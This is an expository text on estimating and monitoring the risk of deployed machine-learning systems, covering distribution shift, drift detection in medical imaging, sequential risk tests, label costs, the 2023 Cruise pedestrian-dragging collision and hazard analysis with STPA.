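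Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on new data too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", as a useful but imperfect rule for choosing a model. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that if models' accuracies on new data, plotted against their accuracies on familiar data, lie close to a straight line, a developer can use the line to predict another model's accuracy on the new data. For example, if older robot models scored 97% and 98% in the first city and 92% and 94% in the second, a new model that scores 99% in the first should score about 96% in the second.

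The company needs results from the second city to draw this line, so the method cannot predict performance in conditions nobody has sampled. Accuracy can also fall sharply even when the line fits, as in the example, where the new model is the best of the three but its error rate quadruples.

Recent evidence on how often the pattern holds is mixed:

- *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) supports it. A language model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar data better than several measures of the model's internal structure did.
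- *DeconDTN-Toolkit* examined data from several sources in which the frequency of each outcome within a source changed. Accuracy for the worst-off group before the change was a poor guide to that group's accuracy afterwards.
- *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the relationship can reverse. With many wrong labels in the training data, models that were more accurate on familiar images were less accurate on new ones. On satellite images, the normal pattern returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.
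- *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tested technical measures that developers use to choose between models. A measure that worked for ordinary test images did not necessarily work for blurred or otherwise altered ones.

A developer might instead estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, for instance from the model's confidence. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), such estimates become less reliable under distribution shift because they usually depend on the outputs of the model under test. For example, a robot may mistake a snow-covered car for a snowdrift with high confidence, which would raise its estimated accuracy.

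A good score in familiar conditions is a reason to shortlist a model, but it does not establish the model's error rate in other conditions.

### What a test without failures proves

The worst failures are often too rare to appear in a test at all. Suppose each trial is independent and fails with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

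p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the robots make 3,000 crossings in the first city without hitting anyone, the company can say with 95% confidence that they hit someone in fewer than one crossing in 1,000 in that city's mix of weather. Only about 30 of those crossings are in snow, so the upper bound for snow alone is roughly 10%. No kind of weather is more than five times as common in the second city as in the first, so the overall bound there could rise to one in 200, provided that the risk within each kind of weather stays the same.

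The same arithmetic explains how many training runs Platte and colleagues consider necessary. If 5% of runs were bad, the chance of seeing no bad runs in 59 would be just under 5%. A developer therefore needs at least 59 runs, all of them good, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs are bad.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a well-known RAND report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. Real fleets have failures, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Ladkin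 (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to other safety engineers, criticises the report for not mentioning two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is close to RAND's smaller figure, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. More common outcomes need fewer miles. Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, which gives an upper bound on the rate of about 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. It also reports none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but the upper bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so that record alone doesn't show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate.

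The calculation also assumes that the conditions and the system stay the same. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. They also come from cities with little or no snow, so they are no evidence of how the cars drive in snow.

### Which figures can a risk file defend?

A risk file is a developer's record of how it assessed a system's risks. The robot company could include all of the figures below in its risk file, but some depend much more than others on what happens in the second city.

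| Figure | Can the company defend it? |
|---|---|
| 30% error in snow | Yes, with its range of 21% to 40%, for storms like those in the test |
| 1.65% average error in the first city | Yes, while the weather and the robots' surroundings stay similar |
| 2.81% average error in the second city | Only if the forecast of 5% snow is right and each kind of weather is no harder there |
| No more than 4.25% in the second city | Yes, if no kind of weather becomes more than five times as common and error rates within each kind carry over |
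| Fewer than one collision in 1,000 crossings | Yes, for the first city's conditions and the version tested |

The 2.81% rests on a guess about the future, even though it looks as precise as the 1.65%. Mukundan and colleagues argue that writing down a probability distribution does not show that future use will follow it. They accept that a distribution may be defensible for a system with a narrow, well-defined task. For other systems, they say, scenario tests support narrower claims. For example, the company can defend the claim that its model makes errors in 30% of snowy crossings like those it tested, without knowing how much it will snow.

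The company can also turn the guess into a condition that it can check after launch by counting snowy crossings. If rain makes up 9% of crossings, the average error stays within the 2.5% limit as long as snow makes up no more than about 3.9%. The company expects 5% snow, so it should not launch in the second city without changing the model or how it uses the robots.

The simplest change would be to keep the robots inside when it snows. The average error would then be 1.36% in the first city and 1.38% in the second, so the snow forecast would hardly matter. The estimate would depend instead on whether the robots can recognise snow and get off the road in time, which the company can test before launch.

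## How can monitoring tell harmful shift from harmless change?

After launch, the robot company can look for change by comparing new camera images with those from its test, which engineers call **drift detection**, or by checking whether the robots' decisions were right. Comparing images takes little extra work because the robots already record them. Checking decisions requires ground truth, so someone has to determine whether each crossing was safe.

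The two checks can disagree. If the city replaces its yellow street lamps with white ones, every night-time image changes and drift detection would raise an alarm, but the model may judge crossings as well as before. Drift detection would miss drivers starting to speed on one road, because the road looks the same even though it is less safe to cross.

### Chest X-rays in the pandemic

Hospitals saw this kind of disagreement in 2020. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A model checked each image for 14 conditions. A statistical test then compared samples of 500 images from different months, using the images and the model's outputs but no correct answers.

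The test detected a change after COVID-19 arrived, with some delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed. A hospital that treated the drift alarm as proof of failure would have switched off a model that, by this measure, worked about as well as before.

The stable average does not prove that the shift was harmless either. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. The correct answers used for scoring also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and such software can become less accurate when the patients or the reports change.

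The absence of an alert from a drift detector is also weak evidence that the data has not shifted. In one study, with samples of 4,000 images, the detector picked up additional male patients only once they replaced 40% of the sample, and with 500 images it never did. It detected additional patients aged 18 to 35 at 5%, but those over 65 only at 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

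*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that a drift score for chest X-rays in Massachusetts rose in March 2020 and stayed high. From May, the model reading the X-rays got better at detecting lung opacity, while its performance on some other findings rose and fell. The high score correctly indicated that the images had changed, but it didn't show whether the model had become better or worse.

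The same pandemic did harm other models. *The Silent Problem* (2022) describes research by Parikh and colleagues on models that use insurance claims and health records. When patients moved to telemedicine and spent less time in hospital, a model that predicts deaths among cancer patients identified a smaller share of those at high risk. A likely reason for the difference is that fluid in a lung looks much the same in any year, whereas a record without hospital visits no longer meant that a patient was well.

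Drift detection can still be informative. *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) found that, on two public X-ray datasets, drift measures calculated without correct labels correlated with measures that used them. But a hospital cannot tell from this correlation whether a particular alarm signals a harmful shift.

### Changes that are harmless by design

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on changes that could not do harm. Their X-ray models convert each image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculate each output as a weighted sum of them. Different numbers can give the same sum. If an output were a + b, for example, raising a by one and lowering b by one would leave it unchanged. The researchers altered the internal numbers in this way, so all 18 outputs stayed the same apart from rounding errors.

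A monitor that compared the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and one that compared outputs raised none. A further experiment on two other models used small internal changes that did shift the outputs. The internal monitor missed all six changes and the output monitor caught the four larger ones, so neither monitor is more sensitive in every case.

Badea and colleagues also altered the images with blur, noise, rotation and other effects. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The size of the internal change was a poor guide to how much the models' probabilities worsened. The average change in the predicted probabilities was a better guide to this worsening, but a poor guide to the loss of AUC. The two main models did not meet the researchers' own quality standard, although the two in the further experiment met the standard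 set for them.

Comparing inputs or outputs over time can't reveal a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. To detect the shift, monitoring must compare the model's outputs with correct answers.

### Testing for an increase in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test the risk directly. The monitor chooses between two hypotheses:

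H₀: current risk ≤ original risk + ε

H₁: current risk > original risk + ε,

where ε is the tolerance, the increase that the organisation is prepared to accept. Suppose a hospital's X-ray software made errors on 5% of images before launch and the tolerance is two percentage points. The monitor should raise an alarm only when there is good evidence that the error rate exceeds 7%, however much the images have changed.

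An ordinary statistical test is valid for only one look at the data. If the hospital ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a similar problem with a bound that should have failed 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Splitting the allowed false-alarm rate across all the looks prevents this but makes real problems harder to detect.

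Their **sequential test** permits any number of looks:

1. The hospital chooses the largest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%, and usually splits it equally between the two bounds below.
2. It calculates an upper bound U on the original risk from the cases held out before launch.
3. As each new correct answer arrives, it calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the average risk since monitoring began.
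4. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. The mathematics resembles that of a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how often she checks her total. A monitor can likewise "bet" that the risk is above the limit and raise an alarm only when its winnings would be very unlikely if the risk were within the limit.

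The method can be used even if the type of shift is unknown and the risk keeps changing. It assumes that cases are independent and that the loss has a maximum, so it suits errors scored as 0 or 1 but not financial losses with no upper limit. It also needs the correct answers for at least some cases, though these may arrive late.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, covered with zigzags or moved within the image. Only moving the digits consistently pushed the risk beyond a tolerance of ten points, although a person would probably find those the easiest to read. In another, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently pushed the risk beyond a tolerance of five points. The test did not flag obvious changes that did little damage. Both experiments used artificial changes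 to standard image collections, with every correct answer available.

One difficulty for a hospital using this test is uncertainty about the original risk. If the 5% error rate was estimated from 1,000 held-out images, its upper bound would be about 6.4%, and the alarm threshold would rise from 7% to about 8.4%. A true error rate of 8% would probably never trigger an alarm. With 10,000 held-out images, the threshold would be about 7.4%.

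Good early results can also hide a later decline, because the test uses the average error rate since monitoring began. If the software makes errors on 5% of its first 2,000 images and 8% after that, the average does not pass 7% until another 4,000 images have gone by. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every step and an alarm is raised when any of the tests raises one. False alarms will then happen eventually, and the guarantee covers only the average wait for one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, that wait is at least 1/δ steps, so at 5% it could be as short as 20 images. To guarantee an average wait of at least 10,000 images, the hospital would have to set δ at 0.01%, which slows the detection of real problems.

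### Combining a few true labels with many synthetic ones

Correct answers, or labels, are usually the most expensive part of monitoring. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by having another model supply synthetic labels. In its simplest form, their estimate is

risk = average loss on unlabelled cases, scored with synthetic labels + average of (true loss − synthetic loss) on labelled cases.

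Suppose the hospital's software disagrees with a second model on 10% of 1,500 unlabelled X-rays. Doctors label 100 more. On these, the software disagrees with the second model 11 times and with the doctors 8 times, so the second model's synthetic labels overstate the error rate by three points. The corrected estimate is 10% − 3% = 7%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model adds noise and can make the method slower than using the true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues put this estimate into the sequential test and prove that the limit on false alarms still holds, assuming that every round includes some true labels and that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. A hospital that labelled only the X-rays that worried a doctor would break the second assumption, so it should label a random sample instead.

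In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The two tasks were to monitor an image classifier as its images became noisier and a small language model as its questions became harder.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with synthetic labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
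| Answering questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The synthetic labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. On the images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. Better labelling models helped more. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 528 with the weakest labelling model and step 461 with the strongest, and adjusting the weight of the synthetic labels over time brought these down to 509 and 450.

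The gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which a hospital might find too high. A labelling model, like the jury of models for radiology reports, can also share a weakness with the model it checks. The true labels correct for this, but the synthetic labels then add little information.

### How many labels does a test need?

Even a single test with no repeated looks can be expensive. Suppose the error rate of the X-ray software has risen from 5% to 8%, and the hospital wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power). With a tolerance of two points, the test has to distinguish 8% from 7%. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives

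n = [(1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) ÷ (0.08 − 0.07)]² ≈ 4,200 labelled cases.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If a radiologist took three minutes to label each image, the work would take 210 hours. The number depends heavily on how far the true error rate is above the limit, and on the chance of a false alarm that the hospital accepts:

| True error rate | Tolerance | Chance of a false alarm | Labelled cases |
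|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 5% | 4,200 |
| 8% | 2 points | 25% | 1,600 |
| 8% | None | 5% | 380 |
| 9% | 2 points | 5% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 2 points | 5% | 500 |

A hospital can therefore detect a sudden collapse with fairly few labels, but detecting a decline just beyond the tolerance takes thousands. Removing the tolerance would eliminate the need for most of them, but it would also trigger alarms about declines too small to matter.

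A rare disease requires far more X-rays. Suppose the 5% and 8% are the shares of ill patients whom the software misses, and one patient in 1,000 has the disease. Finding 4,200 ill patients would take 4.2 million X-rays, or 210 years at a hospital that takes 20,000 a year. A network of 100 such hospitals would need about two years. If the hospital instead measured errors across all patients, it would have 4,200 cases within 11 weeks, but only about four of those patients would be ill, and missing all four would raise the overall error rate by just 0.1 percentage points.

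For loans, the main obstacle is the delay before outcomes are known. Suppose a bank grants 350 loans a month and uses a model to predict whether each borrower will default within two years. If conditions change in January, the bank needs 12 months to grant 4,200 loans under the new conditions and another 24 months to learn how the last of them turned out. By then it will have granted 12,600 loans using the model since the change. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier signal, but the link between missed payments and default can shift too, as may have happened in 2020 when lenders let borrowers postpone payments.

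### When using the model changes the answers

Using a model can also corrupt the labels. The device from the first section raises an alarm for 80 of 100 patients who would fall ill without treatment, and for 90 who would stay well. Suppose early treatment prevents the illness in 60 of the 80 and has no effect on the 90 who would have stayed well.

| | If nobody acted on the alarms | What the records show after treatment |
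|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then illness | 80 | 20 |
| Illness without an alarm | 20 | 20 |
| Alarm, no illness | 90 | 150 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alarms that look right | 47% | 12% |

A monitor that compares these records with the original test would report a serious decline, although the device is as accurate as before and has helped prevent 60 illnesses. Missing a real harm is more dangerous. If nurses grow tired of the alarms and treatment now prevents only 30 illnesses, 30 more patients fall ill, but apparent sensitivity rises from 50% to 71%.

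Lenders have a related problem, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It therefore has no labels that would reveal whether its model has started to reject good borrowers.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the model's output from a small random group and see what happens to them. A bank can do this by lending to a few applicants the model would reject and accepting some additional defaults. A hospital usually cannot withhold a warning that might save a life. It could run a new model silently before doctors act on it, but this gives a baseline only for that period. Afterwards, doctors who have not seen the alarm could judge from test results taken before treatment whether a patient was already becoming ill. This works only if the disease shows signs before treatment stops it.

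Withholding also makes labels scarcer. If the bank lends to one in 50 rejected applicants, it needs 210,000 rejections to collect 4,200 outcomes.

### What practitioners told NIST

These methods assume that an organisation knows its original risk, collects labels and wants to find problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) reports that these conditions are often missing. For the report, NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report focuses on generative AI but presents its concepts as relevant to other machine learning.

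Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality.
- **Security:** whether it is vulnerable to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
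- **Large-scale impacts:** what wider effects it has on people.

Drift is mainly a matter of functionality. One workshop participant asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. Without a baseline, the current risk can't be compared with the original risk. Participants also reported that they lacked high-quality ground truth and had difficulty tracking performance over long periods. One asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift, which is similar to the problem of the treated patients. Rao and colleagues record the question but no answer.

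Another barrier was that monitoring takes computing power, people to check outputs and experts who are hard to hire. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Even willing organisations can be slow, and another participant described waiting months for permission to run field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

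Incentives may be harder to fix than cost. Participants said that customers have to want monitoring before developers will build it, that competition rewards speed, and that companies have little reason to report incidents. A company also avoids having to explain bad results if it does not measure its error rate. The participants chose to attend, so their views do not show how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues do not recommend a particular test or tolerance, and they list as open questions who should monitor and who should fix problems.

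### Who sets the tolerance, and what should an alarm trigger?

Dolin and colleagues argue that in medicine the tolerance should reflect what counts as a clinically meaningful drop in performance. That is a judgement about harm, so the people accountable for the harm should make it before launch. In a hospital, these would be senior clinicians, with advice from patients. It helps to express the tolerance as a number of patients. At 20,000 X-rays a year, a tolerance of two percentage points means accepting up to 400 additional wrong results annually without an alarm.

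The developer should supply the original error rate, and a statistician can calculate how many labels a given tolerance requires. Neither should choose the tolerance alone, because both would have fewer alarms to deal with if it were loose. Where the law requires monitoring but lets the developer set the tolerance, a hospital can write a stricter one into its contract.

A single tolerance can be too crude because errors differ in how much harm they do and which patients they affect. But ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting each test's rate to 0.5% would bring that chance back to about 5%, but each test would then need about 7,800 labelled cases instead of 4,200. Most hospitals would have enough labelled cases to set separate limits only for the few errors and groups that matter most.

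The response to an alarm should depend on what the monitor measured. Badea and colleagues suggest that a change in a model's internal numbers may justify checking the equipment and the data, while evidence of harm supports human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version. For the X-ray software, the hospital could agree on the following plan:

| Alarm | First step | If the problem is confirmed |
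|---|---|---|
| Images have changed | Check for new scanners, software updates and a different mix of patients | Label a random sample and test the risk |
| Outputs have changed | Label a random sample immediately | Recalibrate the software or limit its use |
| Risk exceeds the tolerance | Have a doctor review every result, or stop using the software | Return to an earlier version, retrain or withdraw |

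Kore and colleagues recommend drift detection partly to reduce labeling, since a hospital can then reserve full evaluations for when the inputs have changed. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing first for changed data and then for worse performance. This plan is sensible as long as the hospital also regularly labels a small random sample. Otherwise, a concept shift could go unnoticed for years.

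The labeled sample also has to reflect the current mix of patients. If a hospital always labels cases from 90 men and 10 women, and the software is less accurate for women, the sample will not show the rise in errors if women become the majority of patients. Drift detection could prompt the hospital to change its sample.

An alarm about risk does not identify the cause. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) criticize existing monitors, including the one from Zhang and colleagues, for this limitation. If a hospital's new scanner is the cause, the hospital can send that scanner's images to a radiologist and keep using the software for the rest. If the disease has changed, every image is suspect. Someone therefore has to examine the errors before the hospital chooses a fix.

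Monitoring has to start again after a repair. A retrained model has a different error rate, so the hospital needs new held-out cases to set the baseline, drawn from both the original conditions and those that caused the alarm.

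## What can be done about failures that nobody foresaw?

A risk register lists the harms an organisation has thought of, with a probability and a severity for each. An event missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated total risk, however severe it would be. ISO 21448 includes a class of unknown unsafe scenarios, and NIST's framework includes an outcome on previously unknown risks, but neither can give the probability of an event nobody has identified.

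A better analysis would have found some of the missing events, but others are too odd for anyone to list. A 2023 collision in San Francisco had elements of both.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise was a driverless taxi company, owned mostly by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the events, and Cruise (2024) published the analysis with a law firm's report on the company's response. Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

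| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car keeps accelerating because its software predicts that she will leave its lane in time. |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and a Nissan in the next lane cross, but the software does not consider collisions between other road users. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. |
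| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. |
| −0.25 | The software detects an obstacle and sends a command to brake. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and runs over her. The software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

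Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software registered a side impact because the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg just before contact. If it had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop.

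These accounts have limits. The law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, since the Nissan hit the woman two seconds before that.

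### Could anyone have foreseen it?

According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They had a point about the exact sequence, since nobody would list a woman bouncing off a Nissan and landing with one leg raised as a hazard. But the dragging required only that someone was under the car and that the software had misjudged the collision, and it is easy to list "someone may be under the car after a collision" as a hazard. As with the opioid in the section on EU law, whether an event was foreseeable depends on how broadly the assessor describes it.

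After the collision, Cruise searched its driving records and ran simulations. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles, which at that rate gave them a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision. A fleet the size of Waymo's, driving two million miles a week, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks on average, although Cruise's chief executive had called the collision an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise could estimate the rate only because its engineers had learned from the collision what to simulate.

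### Which safeguards would have helped?

Several safeguards could have prevented or shortened the dragging without anyone having imagined the Nissan.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | What its designers must expect |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down for anyone in the crosswalk ahead | A lower speed and more time to brake | People are unpredictable |
| Assume that a person who vanishes from tracking is still nearby | Earlier braking | Tracking sometimes fails |
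| After hitting a possible person, wait for remote staff | No dragging | Software can misjudge a collision |
| Keep a safety driver in the car | No dragging, and perhaps a gentler impact | Something will go wrong |
| Stop if the wheels do not turn as expected | Shorter dragging | Wheels can slip or jam |

Cruise's car already had the wheel check, which stopped the car after it had dragged a person 20 feet, even though the software never recognised that a person was there. Without the check, the car might have gone up to 100 feet.

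The smallest addition would have been to make the car wait for remote staff to confirm that it could move after a collision. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's shorter paper on the case, also recommends waiting for their confirmation. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because of earlier criticism over stranded taxis blocking San Francisco's streets. If so, a measure meant to keep traffic moving made an unfamiliar kind of accident much worse. Waiting would have blocked the lane a little longer, but only after a collision.

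### Searching for unsafe interactions

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a system's parts. Engineers ask how each part could fail, what would follow and how to prevent it. That works well for a broken sensor, but Exponent found no broken part in the Cruise car. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact unsafely, as Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook*. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out its five steps, which a driverless taxi company could apply as follows:

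1. **Define the losses and hazards.** One loss is an injury to someone outside the taxi. One hazard is that the taxi moves while a person is under it.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The software controls the motor and brakes, remote staff can override the software, and sensors and cameras send information to both.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The command to pull over after a collision can be unsafe in four ways. The software may fail to give it, leaving the taxi in fast traffic. It may give the command with someone underneath, give it before anyone has checked, or continue it after the wheels meet resistance.
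4. **Ask why this might happen.** The software could have the wrong point of impact or a faulty map, and the sensors have a blind spot under the taxi.
5. **Write safety requirements.** After hitting a possible person, the taxi must not move until someone confirms that nobody is underneath.

This analysis never mentions another car. But it is easier to write with hindsight, and a failure mode analysis could have produced the same requirement if it had listed "misjudges the point of impact" as a failure of the collision software.

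Some better evidence supports STPA. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used failure mode analysis, but took 22 minutes longer on average. Teikari, reviewing methods for control systems in nuclear plants, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that older methods missed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement also relies on hindsight, but the pilot took little staff time.

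Learned components make STPA harder because engineers cannot tell from a neural network's design when it will give a command. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a version that also covers the development process and the functions of the learned component. The extended version identified more hazards but was more complex and took longer.

Leveson writes that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. This is fair if the phrase means hazards that engineers would otherwise discover only in operation. But STPA still depends on people to think of the hazards, and it gives no estimate of how many they have missed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) gives a more modest argument for STPA, that older tools' assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

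### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

A developer can also build a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that the model abstains and a fallback takes over. Cruise's software had a simple version of this. When it could not classify an obstacle, it treated the obstacle as a possible person, which is why the car braked at all. But the car dragged the pedestrian because the software misidentified where the impact was, and a detector of unfamiliar objects does not check for that kind of error.

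A system should abstain when

probability of error × harm of error > cost of abstaining.

Suppose that driving on with someone underneath does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute. The taxi should then wait unless the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. The software would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately in the situations where it has the least data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) observed that models were often overconfident and that correcting this was harder for data unlike the training data. A fixed rule to wait after every such collision avoids the need for these estimates.

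Detectors also have a limit that no improvement in their design can remove. Let α be the share of familiar inputs that a detector rejects by mistake. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common in use as it was in training, then

share of new inputs rejected ≤ k × α.

In the delivery robots' second city, each kind of weather is at most five times as common as in the first. If only the mix of weather changes, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate in the first city can flag at most 5% of crossings in the second, even though the model's average error rate rises from 1.65% to 2.81%. Detecting a change in the mix requires comparing many inputs at once, as in the previous section.

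The bound is of little use for inputs that never appeared in training, because k then has no limit. A detector is not guaranteed to catch them either, because every useful detector accepts some inputs, and a new situation could consist entirely of inputs that it accepts. If a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images in a test, that result is therefore evidence only about the kinds of image in that test. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag random noise. Newer detectors may well do better on noise, but the same argument applies to them.

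False alarms limit what a detector can safely trigger. If one scene in a million is both unfamiliar and dangerous, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary scenes raises about 10,000 false alarms for each such scene. People soon ignore such a detector, and a taxi that braked hard at every alarm would cause crashes. Slowing slightly would be more sensible.

### Handing over to a person or a simpler system

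People make good fallbacks only when they have enough time. Exponent cites studies in which drivers took about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Braking would have added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Cruise car hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so a typical driver who reacted only to the first collision would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed hitting her and would not have driven on without checking.

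These times are for people who are already driving. Someone taking over from software must first work out what is happening, and a remote assistant also has to wait for a connection. Remote staff could not have prevented the first impact, but they could have stopped the dragging if the car had needed their permission to move. Remote staff also make mistakes, as when a Waymo assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

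Cruise had an automatic fallback too. Its cars entered one of five "degraded states", ranging from a need for maintenance to a quick stop in the lane, when they detected a malfunction. On 2 October nothing malfunctioned until the wheels slipped. A fallback that depends on a fault report gives no protection when the software is wrong but reports no fault, so it needs a separate trigger, such as contact with the bumper. It also must not share the main system's weakness. The grid operator's older formula was a good fallback because its error stayed the same in cold weather.

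### Releasing in stages and limiting exposure

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users, easy conditions or close supervision, and relaxes these limits as evidence accumulates. This reveals frequent failures quickly. If a fault affects one trip in 10,000, a first stage of 30,000 trips has a 95% chance of revealing it. For the type of collision whose frequency Cruise later estimated, the same chance would require 30 million to 300 million miles of driving, or roughly 6 to 60 times as far as its cars had driven.

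No affordable trial would have reliably revealed that fault. But if Cruise had kept safety drivers in its cars longer, one would have been present when the fault appeared. Koopman argues that Cruise removed the drivers too early, despite many incidents in which its cars had got in the way of emergency crews. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already asked Cruise to scale back in August 2023, after a collision with a fire truck.

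A developer can also limit how much damage a system can do before someone reviews the results. The property company whose automated system kept buying houses in the pandemic lost about $70,000 on each one. Without predicting the pandemic, the company could have limited the system to 500 purchases until it had checked what the first houses sold for. A similar loss per house would then have cost it $35 million instead of $420 million.

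### Switching off

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. They did not have the company's later estimate of the risk, which took more than three weeks to produce. It put the chance of a repeat at 1% to 10% over another million miles, which may make the decision look defensible in hindsight.

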